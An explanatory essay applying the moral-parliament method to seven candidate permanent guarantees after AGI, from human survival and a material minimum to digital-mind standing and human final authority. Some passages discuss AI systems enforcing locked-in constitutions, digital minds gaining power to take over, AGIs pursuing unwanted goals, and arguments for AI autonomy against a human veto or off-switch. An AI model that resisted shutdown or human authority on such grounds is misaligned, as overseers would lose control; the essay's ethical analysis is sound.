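# Testing permanent post-AGI guarantees with a moral parliament

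## Moral uncertainty, moral parliaments and permanent guarantees

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, may allow people to make commitments that are close to irreversible, so they may be unable to correct mistakes later. People who disagree about ethics, or are unsure about it, would then need a way to choose which commitments to make permanent. Utilitarians and people who put rights first, for example, would judge a ban on certain kinds of suffering differently, as they would a promise that everyone will always have enough to live on.

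The moral parliament, one proposed way to choose under moral uncertainty, is an imagined assembly in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely that theory seems. The delegates bargain and vote. Philosophers devised it for one person's ordinary choices, such as what to eat. Here the delegates have the harder task of voting on seven guarantees that people might want to make permanent after AGI. Which guarantees would win is a separate question from whether anyone should make anything permanent now.

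### Why lasting commitments might become feasible

Regimes and constitutions have decayed partly because the people who upheld them died, changed their minds or lost wars. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could remove most of these causes. An institution could store its goals as whole minds, either emulated human brains or purpose-built AI systems, and consult them about cases its founders did not foresee. Digital error correction would keep the stored copies exact, and keeping copies in many places would protect them from any local disaster. Goal drift is harder to prevent, because an AI system has to keep learning to be useful, and learning might change its goals. They propose restarting an untouched copy of the original for important decisions, resetting working systems often to a tested state, and having systems with less exposure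 to new information supervise those with more. An institution that also had uncontested military and economic dominance could hold off human rivals, and they think it could last for millions of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) applies the scheme to a constitution. In its scenario, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand the text and enforce it, gives that AGI authority over police and military machines, and periodically reloads the original version to check that its working copies have stayed loyal.

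All of this concerns what is feasible more than what is likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in as a point after which far fewer outcomes for some feature of the long-term future remain realistic. They regard the steps about storage and defence as solid, but the steps about aligning AI systems and preventing drift as less certain, since they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers guarantees that the United States might build into its AI systems, is more doubtful on this point. AI systems help to build their successors, so each one would have to refuse to help with any successor that lacked the guarantee, and developers already struggle to steer even a single system reliably. The same technique could also lock in malicious or badly chosen principles. The problem of choosing a guarantee does not depend on the most ambitious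 version of the argument, though, because even a guarantee that held for only three centuries would outlast everyone who voted for it, at least at present human lifespans.

### Being unsure about morality

Moral uncertainty is doubt about what one ought to do that remains when the facts are settled. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether she must give the money away. In the book's second example, the members of a government considering a carbon tax know what it would cost people now and what it would do for people later, but not how to weigh one against the other.

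A person's credence in a moral theory is how likely she thinks the theory is to be correct, as a percentage. Someone might have 50% credence in utilitarianism, 30% in a theory of rights and 20% in something else. MacAskill and colleagues add choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a given theory. Some theories only rank options, while others also indicate how much better one option is than the next. The precise credences do not matter to MacAskill and colleagues' general argument, but they matter a good deal in a parliament, where a few percentage points may decide whether a motion reaches its threshold. That is a reason to run any such vote under several sets of credences.

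Some philosophers hold that Alice should do whatever the true moral theory requires, regardless of her doubts about which theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, note this dispute and set it aside. They assume there is also a second sense of "should", in which a person acts well given her own credences, much as someone can sensibly pack a raincoat on a day that turns out dry. The moral parliament is an attempt to spell out that second sense.

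### Three simple rules and Kira's dinner

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) use a small example to compare simpler alternatives to the parliament. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry for dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. On Human Welfare, only the welfare of humans counts. Vertebrate Welfare adds pigs and many other animals but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, while Animal Welfare includes every animal. On No Pork, eating pork is always wrong. Each of the three welfare views permits only the dish that produces the most welfare by its own count.

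| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that the dish is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible | 30% |

The simplest rule is to follow the theory one has the highest credence in. For Kira that is Human Welfare, so she orders the pie, although she is 60% confident that doing so is wrong. The result also depends on how one divides up the theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If this person splits the 90% evenly among ten varieties of utilitarianism, each has only 9%, and under the rule the person must act on egoism.

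A second rule is to choose the option that is most likely to be permissible. Kira then orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. This rule adds together the credence in varieties of a theory that agree on an option, so the counting problem goes away. But it doesn't account for how much is at stake. On Human Welfare, the wrong dish means slightly less pleasure for Kira, while on the other views it may mean the slaughter of an animal that matters morally, or the breach of an absolute prohibition. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, give a starker case. A person has 60% credence in a theory on which killing someone would have marginally better consequences than not killing, and 40% in a theory on which killing is very wrong. Under both rules so far, this person should kill.

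The third rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, brings the stakes in. Each theory gives every option a score, and the person takes the average of the scores, weighted by credence:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum, over all theories, of (credence in the theory × the theory's score for the option)

Kira's story doesn't include scores, but Newberry and Ord think the curry would probably win. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each dish loses points for falling short of a theory's best dish. On Human Welfare, the linguine loses 1 point and the curry 2. On Vertebrate Welfare, the pie loses 20 and the curry 1. On Animal Welfare, the pie and the linguine lose 20 each, and on No Pork, the pie loses 50. Weighted by Kira's credences, the averages are −18 for the pie, −2.4 for the linguine and −1.1 for the curry. The curry is the dish least likely to be permissible, and the theory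 Kira finds most likely doesn't favour it, but it isn't a serious wrong on any of the theories.

The result depends on the exact scores. If the clams cost only 5 points on Animal Welfare, the linguine's average rises to −0.9 and it beats the curry. Kira would need to know how a clam's suffering on one theory compares with her own lost pleasure on another, and there is no agreed way to find out. A theory with enormous scores could also outweigh all the others, however low her credence in it. MacAskill and colleagues nonetheless defend a form of this rule as the default where theories supply the numbers it needs. It is the parliament's main rival.

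### How the parliament works

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2006 and developed the idea with Toby Ord. Bostrom published an informal sketch on a blog in 2009, and a 2021 report by Newberry and Ord gave the first formal statement. The sketch was openly incomplete and had no rule for setting the agenda. Bostrom said that delegates should not engage in blackmail but that what this ruled out was not fully specified, in a comment reproduced in the LessWrong forum discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*.

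A moral parliament of 100 has one delegate for each percentage point of credence, so Kira's has 40 delegates for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. Before a vote, the delegates negotiate. They may trade votes across motions, propose new options or agree on a compromise. Then each delegate casts one vote. In the version that Newberry and Ord prefer, the delegates believe that a lottery weighted by votes will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes actually wins. This belief gives large delegations a reason to seek the support of small ones.

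They expect Kira's parliament to settle on the curry. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and none strongly opposes the curry. This judgement is informal, and counting the votes makes it look less secure. If every delegate votes for a dish their own theory permits, the curry can get at most 30 votes, from Animal Welfare and No Pork, against 40 for the pie. The Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork delegates can defeat the pie by agreeing on the linguine, which gives it 50 votes. The ten Animal Welfare delegates would have to persuade others to switch to the curry, and it is hard to see what they could offer in return over a single dinner.

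The delegates could offer more if the parliament had other decisions to make. In Bostrom's original example, someone has 10% credence in total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, and 90% in egoism. The utilitarian delegates give way on almost everything and in exchange win the few decisions they care about most, so the person lives selfishly but donates some money to research on existential risk. The delegates can't make this trade if there is only one decision. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes such a case. Option A is vastly worse than option B on the first theory and a tiny bit better on the second, which is slightly more probable. The parliament chooses A. A charter, the set of guarantees that a parliament adopts, suits the method better than a single yes-or-no question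 because the delegates can give way on one guarantee to secure another.

Newberry and Ord see a dilemma in how many decisions a moral parliament should handle together. If it handles each decision separately, it can end up with a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory. Handling all of life's decisions at once avoids this problem, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. Seven guarantees fall between these extremes, since they are few enough to analyse but still give delegates room to trade.

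A theory's influence always depends only on the credence assigned to it. Delegates who consider every motion morally urgent get no extra seats, but they can choose where to use their bargaining power, so the strength of their convictions still affects the result. The parliament therefore never has to compare how bad a clam's suffering is under one theory with how bad a broken prohibition is under another. Splitting a bloc of 90 utilitarian delegates into ten blocs of nine also makes no difference, provided they agree on the vote.

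Majority voting has a defect familiar from voting theory. Suppose that three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks three options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. If the delegates vote on the options in pairs, the order of the votes can decide the outcome, so the lack of a rule for setting the agenda matters. This is a minor problem when choosing dinner, but it would be more serious if a permanent guarantee won because of its place on the agenda.

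### One uncertain person or several real groups

So far the parliament has represented one person's moral uncertainty, as its inventors intended. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the voting with a mathematical model of bargaining, but stress that the bargaining is only a metaphor. The "players" are theories in which one agent has some credence, and there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree.

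Permanent guarantees could also serve as a compromise between groups of people who hold different views and actually bargain with each other. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with serious disagreements might jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give them the power to enforce it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes similar treaties between countries, provided each side can verify that the other's military and police machines are loyal to the treaty.

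Giving seats to groups needs a different justification from giving them to theories. One person can use her own credences to allocate seats among theories. Barrett and Schmidt ask, but leave open, how a whole society should combine individual beliefs into collective credences, and whether to count everybody, only reasonable people, or only those who are party to the decision. The number of people who support a view is not an obvious substitute, because it doesn't measure how likely the view is to be correct.

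Disagreements over how to spend money can be easier to settle because money can be divided. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss splitting donations among the charities that different theories recommend, in proportion to one's credence in those theories. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But a delegation with 20% of the seats cannot receive 20% of a guarantee of human survival, so most compromises over a charter would have to come from trading one guarantee for another or rewording them.

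Governments and political movements can also do things that we can stipulate the delegates in Kira's head never do, such as bluff, blackmail or discover that the lottery is a fiction. They may also leave the negotiations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that advanced AI could let a country bind itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliating would hurt it. The technology that would make a charter enforceable could therefore make threats more credible too.

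In the worked example of seven guarantees, forty delegates can represent either 40% of one person's credence or a group that holds 40% of the seats. The arithmetic of a simple vote is the same in both cases. The two readings diverge once the delegations bargain and their behaviour when talks fail affects the result. They also differ in what a successful vote would justify, because a charter binds people who had no part in choosing it, whereas a person who follows her own credences binds at most herself.

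## Seven candidate guarantees and where they come from

Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners have drawn up several lists of protections that people, animals or AI systems should have once AI is very advanced. These lists show which protections people propose and where the proposals conflict. Their writers did not have a moral parliament in mind, and they mostly do not ask for the protections to be irreversible.

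### Twelve principles for human dignity

Cotton-Barratt's *Human Dignity* (2025) contains the most charter-like list, twelve "Principles for Human Dignity in the Age of AI" with commentary. The idea came from a May 2025 workshop on positive futures with AI, where David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, suggested protecting a simple set of rights. Participants developed the idea in a session, and Cotton-Barratt then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write much of the text. Months later he still doubted that the manifesto was ready, so he published it as a review, as if the document had reached him from the future.

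The first five principles protect a person's body, mind, beliefs, private thoughts and personal property. The next four concern wellbeing: material security, health, education and membership of human communities. In a world of great abundance, material security would mean enough to flourish as well as to survive. The last three cover traditional liberties (such as free movement and free speech), choices that have real effects, and the freedom of each person and community to decide how much technology to live with.

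Cotton-Barratt likes the list mainly because it is minimal. If AI goes well, upholding a few basic rights for everyone could take very few resources, and the decision about what to do with the universe could wait for people who he hopes will be wiser. Groups that disagree about that decision might still agree on the basic rights. He also thinks the guarantees could help long before anyone needed the rights. People's worries about the future are often worries that someone will violate one of these principles, so people who felt sure the principles would be upheld could cooperate more easily while AI was transforming the world. If the rights were the only aim, one could trust future people to work them out, but the reassurance is useful only if it comes early.

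Cotton-Barratt's argument supports credible guarantees more than permanent ones. He would like the principles to become practical guarantees through laws, new governance mechanisms and the specifications that AI companies write for their models, but he does not discuss making them irreversible. His argument still gives some support to durable guarantees, because a guarantee that the next government could repeal would reassure people less.

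Many of the flaws Cotton-Barratt finds in the twelve principles would be more serious if the principles were permanent. The principle of bodily integrity could imply a right to abortion or, if a foetus has bodily integrity too, a ban on it. Read literally, the principle against deception by AI systems would stop them from playing poker. Protection for possessions that are an "extension of self" clearly covers clothes, but it might also exempt a trillionaire's fortune from tax. The list includes no right to have children, and he wonders whether the omission is deliberate, since exponential population growth could eventually leave too few resources for everyone. He also worries that a particular interest might capture the systems that protect people from misinformation, perhaps with no good way to escape. A legislature can amend an ordinary law when such problems appear, but the drafters of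 a permanent charter would have to settle them in advance or name someone to interpret the text. Cotton-Barratt suggests that all twelve principles may work better as guides than as hard rules, which would be a problem if machines were to enforce them.

### Human control and what a society needs

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) puts human control first. Under its 33 principles, humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, and should be able to override those systems and shut them down promptly. Governments must not grant AI systems legal personhood, and developers should not design systems that deserve it. The institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from AI, ratified the text with a coalition of other groups in New Orleans. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists backers including Steve Bannon, Donald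 Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; and trade unions.

A coalition this broad is easier to assemble when signing commits people to little, and the signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. The public support is also less informative than it looks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely US voters, 77% preferred keeping AI under human control and 11% preferred giving it more independence. But the only advantage of independence presented to respondents was greater speed and scale. They did not have to consider AI systems that are sentient or that make better decisions than people do, which are the cases that divide moral theories most.

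Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by William MacAskill, is about what a whole society needs. MacAskill advises against trying to design an ideal society now, because past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. He would instead aim for a society that is well placed to find its own way to an excellent future. To describe one, he adapts John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. MacAskill's provisional list is material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He lists preserving options separately, among the conditions that help a society choose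 its direction, and that condition is in tension with permanent guarantees of any kind.

A society can have all these goods without sharing them. It could be extremely rich and still leave some members with nothing, so MacAskill's abundance supports a material minimum only indirectly. Cotton-Barratt's principle of material security, by contrast, amounts to a material minimum.

### Proposals that cover digital minds and animals

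The twelve dignity principles concern only humans because, according to the preamble, human dignity is the subject on which the drafters can speak with clarity. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) is an attempt to cover other beings, including digital minds. These are minds that run on computers, such as emulated human brains or AI systems with conscious experiences. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, very tentatively, that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. They also propose that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent, and that developers should store enough information about today's most advanced systems to reconstruct them later, at a cost of perhaps 0.1% of the budget for running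 them. In their view, nobody should create a mind whose life will probably be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist, because its maker could have engineered that attitude. They also want to help animals and to put great weight on reducing severe suffering.

They think that humans and digital minds could both do very well. For example, some digital minds might be "super-beneficiaries", with stronger morally relevant interests than any human has. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans received 0.01%, a total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving everything to the super-beneficiaries. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be more than 90% as desirable as giving everything to humans, because total resources would be so enormous.

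Sentientism's *Universal Declaration of Sentient Rights*, an undated thought experiment, rewrites the United Nations' human rights declaration to cover every sentient being, meaning any that can suffer or flourish. It bans slavery and torture and grants a right to leave any country. Its author admits being unsure whether animals need rights they cannot use, or whether wild animals need different rights from companion animals.

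*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the more modest proposal that sentient digital minds should be designed to be able to express their interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say if they want to leave their circumstances. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that some further rights would give digital people more legitimate power and could make it easier for them to take over. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, instead favour some legal rights for AI systems as a way to protect humans. They argue that AGIs will by default pursue goals that humans do not want, and that the resulting competition could turn violent.

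### The text of the seven guarantees

The charter below draws on these proposals, but its wording is illustrative and doesn't come from any single document. "Person" means a human being throughout, so only the suffering ban and standing for digital minds protect anyone else.

| Guarantee | Charter text | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival | Humanity shall continue to exist, and Earth shall remain a safe home for it. | Low catastrophic risk, from Forethought; the clause about Earth is an addition |
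| Material minimum | Every person shall have enough resources for a decent life. | Principle 6 in Cotton-Barratt |
| Mental integrity | No one may use technology to alter a person's mind without that person's informed consent. | Principle 2 in Cotton-Barratt |
| Suffering ban | No one may bring any being, human, animal or digital, into a life of extreme suffering. | Adapted from Bostrom and Shulman |
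| Right to leave | Every person may leave any community or jurisdiction. | Article 13 in Sentientism; principles 10 and 12 in Cotton-Barratt |
| Digital-mind standing | No one may own an AI system that an independent tribunal has judged sentient, or delete it at will. | Added to represent the dispute over AI rights |
| Human final authority | Humans shall have the final say over all major decisions. | The Future of Life Institute's principles on human control |

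**Human survival** goes beyond existing law. Alexander and Simon (2026) write in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that states already have a duty to protect people from being killed by AI, both as individuals and as a species. But humanity could also end because people stopped having children. The charter text covers that case, although it is hard to see how anyone could enforce it without compelling people to have children. The clause about Earth means that a small colony elsewhere would not satisfy the guarantee.

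The **material minimum** could be much more generous. Bostrom and Shulman find it plausible that everybody should have access to a "fantastically good life". They find it somewhat less plausible that each person should have a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and still less plausible that present-day humanity should control a large fraction of them, such as 10%. A decent life for every human would take far fewer resources than that large fraction, and far fewer than a minimum for every digital mind. People could copy digital minds so quickly that, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, a universal safety net would soon require limits on copying.

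**Mental integrity** applies only to technology, so teaching and ordinary argument remain legal. It leaves open whether a conversation with an extremely persuasive AI system counts as altering someone's mind. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Cannes Declaration* (2026) includes a broader principle, "sovereignty of the mind", in response to AI companions whose simulated intimacy can shape what people believe and decide. Consent is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone may agree to a change of motives without foreseeing its drawbacks, and afterwards no longer want to reverse it.

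The **suffering ban** is limited to "a life of extreme suffering" because a ban on creating anyone who might ever suffer extremely would outlaw having children. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger called for a moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. The charter's ban is narrower in that it would allow conscious AI systems that do not suffer terribly, but it is permanent and includes animals. It would be hard to apply to digital minds because, as Metzinger observes in *Applied ethics* (2025), no theory of consciousness is widely accepted, so nobody can clearly determine whether a given system is conscious. He also expects many people to wrongly believe that AI systems are conscious. The tribunal that decides on digital-mind standing would face the same difficulty, probably under heavy public pressure.

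The **right to leave** helps with a problem that Cotton-Barratt finds in his twelfth principle. If each person and each community may choose how much technology to live with, a person's choice can conflict with the community's. He supposes that people may choose freely but cannot always stay where they are. That is tolerable only if they can leave. But the charter text gives nobody a right to enter anywhere else, and it has no exception for prisoners.

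**Digital-mind standing** and **human final authority** could conflict. If deciding which AI systems are sentient is a major decision, then humans have the final say over the tribunal, and an AI system is protected only as long as humans respect the tribunal's rulings.

### Two changes of wording

Digital-mind standing would lose a good deal of support if it were slightly broader and forbade people to switch off a sentient AI system at will, as well as to delete it. Alexander and Simon report that Bengio, Max Tegmark, Yuval Harari and Mustafa Suleyman have recently objected to AI rights because such rights might interfere with an off-switch. Alexander and Simon reply that suspension is different from deletion. If the operators save a system's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its current state, they can restart it later, so switching it off does not end its existence. It restricts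 the system's liberty, much as quarantine or pre-trial detention restricts a human's, and the law permits such restrictions if the authorities follow due process. Under the current charter text, people could switch off a dangerous system immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. An advocate of AI rights might reply that a suspension with no time limit is hardly better than deletion. Alexander and Simon propose regular safety reviews, which the charter text does not require.

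Replacing "sentient" with "a person" would change the support again. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports near consensus that beings that are both sentient and able to act on moral reasons are persons. Alexander and Simon would probably also require an AI person to be able to keep promises, and doubt that a system nobody could align with moral principles would qualify. This version should worry people concerned with safety less, because it would not protect the most dangerous systems. People concerned mainly with suffering would have less reason to vote for it, since a simple digital mind might be in agony without being able to keep a promise.

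Human final authority could be much narrower. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) includes the rule that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. People who expect AI systems to govern better than humans, or who think digital minds deserve a share in government, have good reason to reject a permanent human veto over everything important, but they could accept this rule while giving up almost nothing. The narrow rule would do little for those who fear that humans will gradually lose control of their economies and governments, because that could happen without anyone launching a weapon. An intermediate version would let humans delegate any decision, provided they could always take it back. The charter text allows that reading, but the delegates would still have to agree on which decisions are "major".

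## What each theory's delegates want from the charter

The parliament in the worked example has six delegations. Total utilitarian delegates want the greatest possible sum of welfare, whoever enjoys it. Suffering-focused delegates put preventing suffering first, especially the worst suffering. Rights-based delegates believe nobody may do certain things to a person, however good the results. Sufficientarian delegates want everyone to have enough, perfectionists want people to develop their abilities and achieve great things, and human-centred delegates put human beings ahead of other minds. Each name covers a family of views, so people who share a theory can still disagree about a guarantee.

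### Ten points for each delegation

Every delegation has ten stakes points to spread over the seven guarantees. A positive score means the delegates want the guarantee to be permanent, a negative score means they would rather not have it in the charter, and zero means they are indifferent and abstain. The size of a score shows how much the guarantee matters to that delegation compared with the other six. The scores in each row add up to ten if minus signs are ignored.

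| Delegation | Human survival | Material minimum | Mental integrity | Suffering ban | Right to leave | Digital-mind standing | Human final authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian (T) | +2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| Suffering-focused (N) | −3 | +1 | 0 | +5 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Rights-based (K) | +1 | −1 | +4 | 0 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Sufficientarian (S) | +1 | +5 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
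| Perfectionist (V) | +3 | −2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Human-centred (H) | +2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | +3 |

The scores are illustrative. They are based on the arguments below and some guesses about how each guarantee would work in practice, not on a survey of philosophers. A negative score may reflect only an objection to permanence. Someone can be glad that humanity exists, or that nobody is poor, and still object to a promise that no later generation could take back.

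The fixed budget stops a delegation from gaining weight by claiming higher stakes. A total utilitarian might say that digital-mind standing affects a trillion times more welfare than anything a human-centred delegate cares about. On a shared scale with no upper limit, that claim would outweigh everyone else's scores, but here she has only ten points. A theory's power therefore depends only on its credence, as Newberry and Ord intended. The drawback is that a delegation that thought the whole charter trivial would still have to allocate ten points to it. Some other ways of putting theories on one scale treat such a delegation differently.

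Each delegation has its own budget, so scores are comparable within a row but not between rows. The +5 for the suffering ban doesn't show that suffering-focused delegates care more about the ban than rights-based delegates care about mental integrity. Each delegate has one vote, so in a simple vote on a single guarantee only the sign of a score matters. The sizes matter once the delegations start to bargain, because they show what each would give up first.

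### Counting everyone's welfare

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick pointed out that total utilitarianism favors a larger population over a smaller one if its total happiness is greater, even if people are on average a little less happy. Most of the beings who could be happy after AGI do not exist yet, and many of them might be digital, so total utilitarian delegates judge each guarantee mainly by what it would do for these future beings.

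*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) offers arithmetic that a total utilitarian could use, although its argument does not require utilitarianism. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding extinction and comparable catastrophes this century, and that its future if it does so is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of that best future. Making the future as good as feasible if humanity avoids catastrophe would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Even an improvement from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

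These figures give three of the scores if one stakes point stands for 1% of the value of the best feasible future. A perfect survival guarantee would score +2. Digital-mind standing would also score +2 if it raised the surviving future's value from 10% to 12.5%, and human final authority would score −3 if it lowered that value from 10% to 6.25%. The sizes of the last two effects are invented, but total utilitarians have reasons to expect their directions.

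There might be many digital minds, and their owners may care little about how happy they are. The forum essay *AI welfare vs. AI rights* argues that AI systems with at least the agency and intelligence of adult humans should have legal rights that let them act independently, because freedom would protect their wellbeing better than kind management would. The charter offers sentient systems much less, since it only forbids people to own them or delete them at will. Human final authority could also do harm, because humans might keep most resources for themselves even if digital minds could gain far more welfare from them, and nobody could overrule the decision. In one essay in *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse allow that AI systems might run a near-best society if they reached the right moral view and were motivated to act on it.

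A total utilitarian who worried more about AI systems seizing power would score human final authority differently. She might think that a permanent human veto would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 95% and lower the quality of the surviving future only from 10% to 9.5%. The expected value of the future would rise from 8% to about 9%, so her score would be +1 and she would have two points to use elsewhere. This disagreement is more about facts than ethics, so a "moral" score can depend heavily on empirical guesses.

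The suffering ban scores −1 because total utilitarians object to its being absolute. Suppose that a new way of creating digital minds gives a million of them happy lives and one of them a life of extreme suffering, and that nobody can prevent this or predict which one will suffer. Even if that life is as bad as a thousand happy lives are good, the net result is equivalent to 999,000 happy lives, but the ban forbids it. MacAskill tentatively estimates that, under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering deserve about four to ten times more weight than goods such as happiness. Multiplying the bad life by ten would still leave the equivalent of 990,000 happy lives. The score is no lower than −1 because such cases should be rare, and in most others the ban would prevent misery that total utilitarians also want to prevent.

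The remaining scores are smaller. A material minimum earns +1 because the same amount of money usually helps a poor person more than a rich one. Mental integrity would protect people from rulers who want to make them obedient, but it would also rule out changes that would make unwilling people happier. The right to leave has no clear effect on total welfare, since some people would leave for better lives and others would abandon communities that depended on them.

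### Preventing the worst suffering

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that a person in pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, and that there is no comparable call to make a contented person happier. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has built a simulated moral parliament, describes the strictest version of this view, negative utilitarianism, as giving moral value to avoiding suffering but none to attaining pleasure. Milder versions give happiness some value but hold that it rarely or never compensates for extreme suffering.

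For these delegates, the million happy digital minds do not make up for the one in torment, because never existing harms no one. So the suffering ban is worth half their points to them. It is also the only guarantee that covers animals.

Their −3 for human survival follows from the same reasoning. If happy lives add little or nothing, a guarantee that humanity will continue has few benefits to outweigh the suffering it makes possible. The suffering ban would prevent only some of that suffering, because it covers the creation of beings who face lives of extreme suffering, but not animals already in the wild or people whose lives become terrible later. Suffering-focused delegates also worry about s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, which grow if a surviving civilisation spreads through space. A permanent guarantee would remain in force even if that civilisation produced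 more suffering than anyone could prevent.

The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that negative utilitarianism seems to require a ruler with the right weapon to kill everyone painlessly, since that would end all human suffering. Many people think this well-known objection refutes the theory. But negative utilitarian delegates can vote against the survival guarantee without committing themselves to killing anyone. They can oppose violent extinction, because it would cause terror and pain, and still refuse to promise that humanity will continue whatever happens.

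Other suffering-focused people would change this entry, because humans are the only beings known to care about the suffering of other species, and a humane civilisation might one day relieve much of the suffering in nature. They could raise survival from −3 to 0 and move the three points to digital-mind standing. The table also scores each guarantee separately, so it can't show that these delegates find survival much less alarming if the suffering ban is already in force.

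Uncertainty about future lives makes the suffering-focused theory harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks what follows if people must not create bad lives, have no duty to create good ones, and cannot tell which kind a new life will be. A strict suffering-focused delegate would count the chance of a bad life against creating anyone and count nothing in favour, and so would have reason to oppose almost every birth. This is a reason to doubt the strict version, and it gives those who hold it a further reason to hesitate to guarantee that there will always be more people.

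The other scores are low because the effects are small or uncertain. Digital-mind standing would stop people from owning sentient systems, which could suffer under cruel owners, but its protection from deletion wouldn't help a mind that would be better off not continuing. Mental integrity would forbid technological torture, but also the unwanted removal of pain. Human final authority gets 0 because humans have treated farm animals badly and nobody knows whether AI systems would do better.

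### Rights that no benefit can override

Robert Nozick opened *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the claim that individuals have rights, and that there are things nobody may do to them. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that his theory treats rights as "side constraints", which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. Under this theory, one may not kill an innocent person even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others. Nozick's reason is that people are separate. A patient can sensibly accept pain at the dentist's because she gets the benefit later. When a society sacrifices one member for the rest, it uses that person for the benefit of others, because there is no larger being that both suffers the loss and enjoys the benefit.

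According to the encyclopedia's article, this argument is too hasty. A utilitarian need not believe in any larger being. She can hold that it is rational to reduce harm in general, and that the patient at the dentist's is just the case where only one person is involved. The article's other objection is that Nozick never properly explains why rights should always outweigh welfare, except perhaps when respecting them would lead to catastrophe. The rights-based delegates would answer that the utilitarian has assumed what she needed to prove, that one person's loss and another's gain belong in the same sum.

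Mental integrity receives +4 because altering someone's mind without consent is one of the clearest cases of using a person. The consent requirement matters because Nozick sometimes treats a right as a claim to compensation, so that others may act without a person's consent if they leave him no worse off. A right of that kind would permit the authorities to rewire a reluctant citizen's brain if it made him happier. The charter text would not permit this, and rights-based delegates would insist on keeping that protection.

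The +3 for the right to leave comes from Nozick's account of utopia. He thought it incredible that one kind of society could be best for everyone, and compared people who try to plan such a society to cavemen designing the best possible society for all time. His alternative is a framework in which people form whatever communities they like, including socialist ones, and anyone may leave. Without a right to leave, people could be trapped in a community they joined freely.

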